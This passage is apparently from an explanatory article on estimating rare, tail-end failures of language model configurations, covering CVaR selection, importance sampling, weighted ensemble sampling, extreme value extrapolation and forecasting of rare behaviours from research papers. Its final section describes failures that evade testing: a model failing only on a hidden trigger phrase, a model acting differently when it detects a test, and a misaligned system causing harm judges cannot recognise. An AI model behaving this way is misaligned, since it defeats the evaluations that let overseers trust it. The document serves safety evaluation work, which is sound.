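3. Test the setting in the condition where the pessimistic model's upper limit exceeds the optimistic model's lower limit by the most.
4. Discard either model if its accumulated prediction errors are larger than noise and its own stated uncertainty can explain.

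At the end, for each setting it has tried, the algorithm finds the highest CVaR that any remaining model predicts. It then returns the setting with the lowest such value. This makes the final choice cautious, even though the search is optimistic. The models' predictions are mostly similar for ordinary conditions, so the tests concentrate in the tail, where the predictions differ.

The method reached almost zero error on the artificial function within 30 tests after the first eight, but averaging the models, weighted by how well they fitted, did not. Margraf and colleagues also tried three applied problems, none of them about AI safety: a simulated robot pushing an object, a chemical reactor that can overheat and a program that solves logic problems. The candidate models for the reactor came from reactors of other sizes. Smaller reactors cool more easily, so models fitted to them underestimated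 how often a large one would fail. The method had the lowest average error on the reactor and the logic solver and roughly matched the best alternative on the robot.

Across four problems and four rival methods, the method's final choice was statistically significantly better in 4 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other 12. The significance tests don't correct for the number of comparisons. The experiments used fixed uncertainty margins instead of those in the proof. On the applied problems, nobody could check whether the set contained a correct model.

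A developer of a language model would face two further obstacles. The method needs a numerical description of prompts in which prompts with similar descriptions have similar losses, but a small change of wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The method also treats variation between repeated answers to the same prompt as measurement noise, so it minimises the CVaR of per-prompt averages. That CVaR is low for a system like G, whose failures are spread evenly over all prompts.

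### Twenty prompts and 10,000 calls

Suppose a developer has 20 system prompts and can afford 10,000 test calls. With exponential losses and α = 0.05, the procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Tests per prompt | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 500 | One prompt, with a score about 0.5 too low if all 20 are equally good |
| Lowest estimate, then fresh tests | 450, plus 1,000 for the winner | One prompt and a score without selection bias |
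| Upper bound for each prompt | 500 | All prompts that pass the limit, possibly none |
| Successive rejects | 162 to 1,611 | One prompt, with a score that is still too low |
| Successive rejects, then fresh tests | 145 to 1,450, plus 1,000 for the winner | One prompt, probably better chosen, and a score without selection bias |

Successive rejects needs the fresh tests as much as the simple method does, because its final estimate for the winning prompt includes the early results that helped it avoid elimination. With either method, the developer should first drop prompts that fall below a minimum level of usefulness.

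Whether to bound every prompt or only the selected one depends on how many good prompts there are. Suppose the limit is 4.5 and margins are calculated from the standard error. With 500 tests and the correction for 20 prompts, the margin is 0.78, and a prompt with a true CVaR of 4.0 passes only about 15% of the time. The same prompt passes 81% of the time with 1,000 fresh tests and no correction, because the margin falls to 0.32. If it is the only acceptable prompt, it is better to find it first and then test it again. But if all 20 prompts have a CVaR of 4.0 and their errors are independent, at least one passes the stricter test about 97% of the time, and the developer may be able to choose the most useful of several.

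The developer should choose a system prompt before applying conformal tail risk control. With ten answers per question, 10,000 calls cover 1,000 questions for a single prompt, and 50 of those questions fall in the tail. Dividing the same calls among 20 prompts would leave only two or three tail questions for each. Once the prompt is chosen, the developer should calibrate the filter on new questions and budget separately for the human ratings.

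Bayesian optimisation would help little here, because twenty separately written prompts have no natural order or distance, and you can't infer much about one from testing another. It would be more useful if the candidates were twenty values of one refusal threshold. Tests at 0.50 would then also help predict results at 0.55, and the search could skip most of the range.

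## Failures too rare to appear in the tests

All the procedures so far compare configurations by the failures that occurred in their tests. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 91% chance of not appearing in 901 tests, so it usually has no effect on the estimated CVaR. It can still happen often after launch. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

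### What an empty tail shows

If a configuration fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 901 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 300. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

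The same reasoning limits how much unseen failures can add to CVaR, provided that the loss has a known maximum, b. With 95% confidence, losses above the highest one in the tests make up at most a share 3/n of all cases. As long as 3/n is below α, they add at most (3/n) × b/α to CVaR. Suppose that policy B from the first section has a loss of 12 in each of 901 tests. The upper limit on its true CVaR depends on α and on where the severity scale ends:

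| Tail share α | Maximum loss of 100 | Maximum loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 78 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 340 |
| 0.0033 (3/n) or less | 100 | 1,000 |

When α is 3/n or less, unseen failures could make up the whole tail, so the upper limit on CVaR is b, the maximum loss. If the loss has no maximum, there is no finite limit at any α.

This limit can stop a developer from approving a configuration too early, but it does little to help them choose between configurations. Two configurations with the same results, number of tests and severity scale get the same limit, even if one has a rare and disastrous failure. To tell them apart, the developer has to test more outputs, make failures more common in the tests, or assume a shape for the tail.

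### Thousands of answers to each prompt

The simplest way to find rarer failures is to run each prompt many more times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests from five open-weight models, without using any jailbreak. An automatic judge graded the outputs from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted grades of 0.75 and above as harmful. They also collected one output per request by always taking the most probable next token. The share of requests with at least one harmful output was:

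| Model | One output | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 outputs per request the order reversed. (The paper's text says "Llama-3.2-8B" here, apparently by mistake.) A developer who ranks models by this measure therefore has to decide how many outputs per request to allow, as with systems G and H earlier.

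The measure is also very sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to produce at least one harmful output for 63% of requests. The judge can't have made errors this often on every model, because Olmo would then have scored far above 17.9%. But it could still make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

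With repeated sampling, a developer can select models by the CVaR over per-prompt averages described earlier. At α = 0.05, its tail contains about 16 of the 313 requests. For a model that often fails on its worst requests, a few hundred outputs per request are probably enough. For a model like Olmo, only 56 requests produced any harmful output in 10,000 tries each, so even the worst 16 may have rates so low that measuring them takes thousands of outputs per request. Sampling 10,000 outputs for every request requires 3.1 million outputs per model.

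### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost. The evaluator draws outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, q(x) the probability that the altered model produces it, and h(x) equal 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k outputs from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

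(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If the alteration makes a harmful output 5,000 times more common, that output counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average because the altered model produces output x with probability q(x), and each x contributes h(x)p(x)/q(x). Multiplying the two cancels q(x), and summing h(x)p(x) over all outputs gives the original failure rate. This only requires that the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

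Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 outputs, the altered one fails half the time, and the alteration makes every harmful output more common by the same factor. Estimating the original model's failure rate from 500 of the altered model's outputs then gives a standard error of 4.5% of the true rate. Sampling the original model directly would require five million outputs for the same accuracy.

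Real alterations are less even. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show that the squared standard error, relative to the square of the true rate, is

[(1 − r)/r + D/r] / k

where r is the altered model's failure rate and D measures how unevenly the alteration has raised the probabilities of different harmful outputs. In the example above, r is 0.5 and D is 0. A stronger alteration increases r, but it may also increase D by favouring the failures that are easiest to provoke.

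A large D can go unnoticed. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered model fails in the first way half the time, but in the second way only once in 10,000 outputs. In 95% of runs of 500 outputs, the second kind of failure never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. The standard error from those outputs is only about 4.5% of the estimate, so the estimate looks reliable. In most of the other runs, a single failure of the second kind raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot show whether the altered model has covered failures missing from that sample.

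Angell and colleagues chose an altered version of each model that stayed close enough to the original to keep the estimates stable. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. But the comparison leaves out requests that produced no harmful output in 10,000 ordinary tries, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. One of the paper's estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by ordinary sampling. The original model may be very safe on that request, or the altered model may have missed the way the original fails.

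Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, whose true probabilities they could establish independently, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, defined by whether particular tokens appeared, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after accounting for training the altered model. With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, their estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. They also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores possible outputs by changing them step by step, but it found no events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

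Importance sampling is harder still for long agent sessions, because an output's importance weight is the product of the probability ratios between the two models at every token. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the importance weight is about 21,000. The method also requires access to a model's weights or at least its token probabilities, so a developer often can't use it to compare its own model with a competitor's. And it works only if the altered model fails, which could be dangerous if an agent has real tools.

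### Sampling from the original model

Liu and colleagues do not use the altered model. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates many answers in parallel and pauses at set points to decide which ones should get more computation. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to end in harm. The method could replace those two with 50 copies of them and keep 50 of the other 98. Each copy then has a weight of 0.0004, and each of the others has a weight of 0.0196, so the total weight of each group stays the same. If five of the copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

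The method draws every token from the original model and preserves each group's weight, so its estimate is correct on average however it groups the answers. A poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise. Copies of an answer start with the same words, so 50 copies of two answers provide less information than 50 separate answers. Liu and colleagues group answers by signals inside the model and report that this is more efficient than ordinary sampling on several safety tasks.

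Their method scores outputs on a graded scale, so an evaluator estimating CVaR can reuse the same outputs for a different threshold. This is an advantage over importance sampling, where an alteration aimed at one threshold may sample outputs near another poorly.

### From a failure rate to a CVaR

All three teams estimate the probability of a failure on a fixed prompt, not a CVaR. If the outputs have graded losses, an evaluator can estimate CVaR by sorting the outputs from worst to best and taking the weighted average loss of the worst ones, whose weights add up to α. For a whole test set, the evaluator first divides each prompt's weights by the number of prompts, then pools the outputs from all prompts. A developer can compare the resulting CVaR between configurations if the sample covers the whole tail, not only its most extreme part.

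If the method provides only a failure rate, the developer also needs to know the failure's severity to calculate what it adds to CVaR. That addition is proportional to the failure rate, so if the rate could be wrong by a factor of up to 16 in either direction, an estimated addition of 2 could be anything from about 0.1 to 32. Such an estimate can show that one configuration fails a thousand times as often as another, but not that it fails twice as often.

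### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Another approach is to infer the missing part of the tail from the losses that did occur. For many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ, which measures the typical size of the excess, and a shape ξ, which determines how slowly large losses become rarer. If a share ζ of cases exceeds the threshold, then for any α up to ζ,

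VaR(α) = u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/α)^ξ − 1]

CVaR(α) = [VaR(α) + σ − ξu] / (1 − ξ)

The evaluator estimates σ and ξ from the losses above u, then can calculate CVaR at tail shares too small for the sample. With a threshold of 1, a scale of 1 and 5% of cases above the threshold, the results are:

| Shape ξ | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
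| 0.6 | 3.5 | 42.9 |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 376 |

Raising the shape from 0.2 to 0.6 increases CVaR by about half at α = 0.05 but more than fourfold at α = 0.001. There are often too few large losses to distinguish these two shapes. With 901 tests, 45 losses exceed the threshold, and the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.18 if the true value is 0.2 and 0.24 if it is 0.6. If two configurations had estimates of 0.2 and 0.6, the difference of 0.4 would be 1.3 times its standard error, so the fourfold gap in CVaR at α = 0.001 could easily be noise.

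*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the mean of the tail is finite only if the shape parameter is below 1. The variance is finite only if the shape parameter is below 0.5. The Pareto distribution from the section on sampling error, with an index of 1.5, has a shape parameter of 0.67, so its mean is finite but its variance is infinite.

The threshold also affects the result. A low threshold leaves more losses to fit, but the generalised Pareto distribution may describe them badly. A high threshold leaves too few losses. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, choose the threshold automatically. Their estimates were better than the sample average for some distributions but not all. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024)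 uses the same type of estimate to train policies and sets the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests.

This method gives a CVaR directly, which makes it useful for comparing configurations on losses that vary continuously, such as money lost or records deleted. It is of little use with a judge that has only five grades, because if every loss above the threshold already has the top grade, there is nothing to extrapolate. It also assumes that the rarest failures follow the same pattern as milder ones, which can be wrong. For example, the bug that makes an agent empty an account may be unrelated to its small overspending.

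### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Evaluators can also extrapolate from pass/fail scores if they measure each prompt's failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these rates in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast the highest rate among many more prompts. They transform each rate p into −log(−log p) and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts with higher rates. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest points lie close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it.

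On the original scale, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1%. In base 10, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so the factor is 2/3. Multiplying by 2/3 twice more gives 1.33 and then 0.89. The forecast is therefore that one prompt in 10,000 has a failure rate above 4.6% and one in 100,000 has a rate above 13%.

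Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that another model had written to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, the "failure rate" was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. They forecast results for 10,000 or more prompts from at most 1,000, and compared their method with fitting a normal distribution to all the transformed rates:

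| Forecast | Average error of the tail line | Average error of the normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure rate among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with a rate above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so forecasts of the highest rate were typically wrong by a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. The paper also reports that 72% of the forecasts from the tail line were within one order of magnitude. If that covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, compared with about 2 for most deployment sizes with 100 prompts.

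In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers measured failure rates by repeated sampling and counted any answer containing a key piece of information as a failure. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when the highest rate would exceed one half. This test is closer to how a developer would use the method, though the researchers included only substances for which none of 100 prompts had reached that rate.

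We can also calculate a CVaR from the line, although Jones and colleagues don't. Each forecast rate is a VaR at a small tail share. In the example above, averaging the forecasts over the worst 1 in 1,000 prompts gives a CVaR of 2.5%. This is the average failure rate on those prompts, so it ranks configurations by how often they fail there, not by how severe the failures are.

One of the paper's experiments comes close to testing whether its forecasts can guide selection. A red team could generate attacks with a cheap model or fewer attacks with a more expensive one, and had to predict which would find the prompt with the highest failure rate. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They are better than guessing,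 but a developer shouldn't rely on them to separate configurations with similar risks.

### How the forecasts held up

Later evidence is less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

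They trace the error to three causes. Random variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points. A curved tail can push the forecast in either direction. The forecast is too low when the evaluation set is missing a rare, risky kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts. A set of 44 evaluation prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 deployment prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, even if it fits them well.

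Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecast accurate. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But when they removed the safeguard that stops training from raising risk scores and kept the split between evaluation and deployment prompts fixed, the squared error still fell, from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. A model whose tail is easier to predict can therefore be more dangerous, so developers shouldn't select for predictability alone.

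Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast without fitting a line. If a share F of evaluation prompts have failure rates at or below a limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the limit is 1 − Fⁿ. They tested this on 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, using 30% of the rewordings to predict the rest, and report that the forecasts were accurate. But a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so the test prompts were mostly new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. The forecast is also zero for any limit above the highest failure rate in the evaluation set, where developers most need a forecast.

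In the same experiment, the failure rate could depend heavily on how a request was worded. For one hateful request, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A precise failure rate for a single wording is therefore a poor basis for comparing configurations, and a limited budget is probably better spent on testing more wordings than on sampling more outputs for each one.

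### Failures that no method here can reach

Some failures can't be detected from ordinary test results. Suppose a model always fails on prompts containing one rare phrase and behaves normally on all others. If no test prompt contains the phrase, drawing more outputs or using an altered model won't reveal the failure, because both methods start from the test prompts. Extrapolation doesn't help either, because failure rates on ordinary prompts carry no information about the phrase. The same problem arises with inputs outside the test distribution and with a model that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

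The tests also miss harm that the judge can't recognise, however many outputs it grades. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause such harm. Their experiments cover only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. A failure that develops over weeks of an agent's work, or depends on how other people respond to it, can't appear in tests that don't reproduce those conditions.

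Adversarial search can sometimes find a hidden failure, such as the one triggered by the rare phrase. But Jones and colleagues caution that it can also find failures too rare to matter in practice. The search doesn't measure how often a failure would happen, and without a probability the developer can't include it in a CVaR. The developer can still reject the configuration because of the failure, or repair it and test again.
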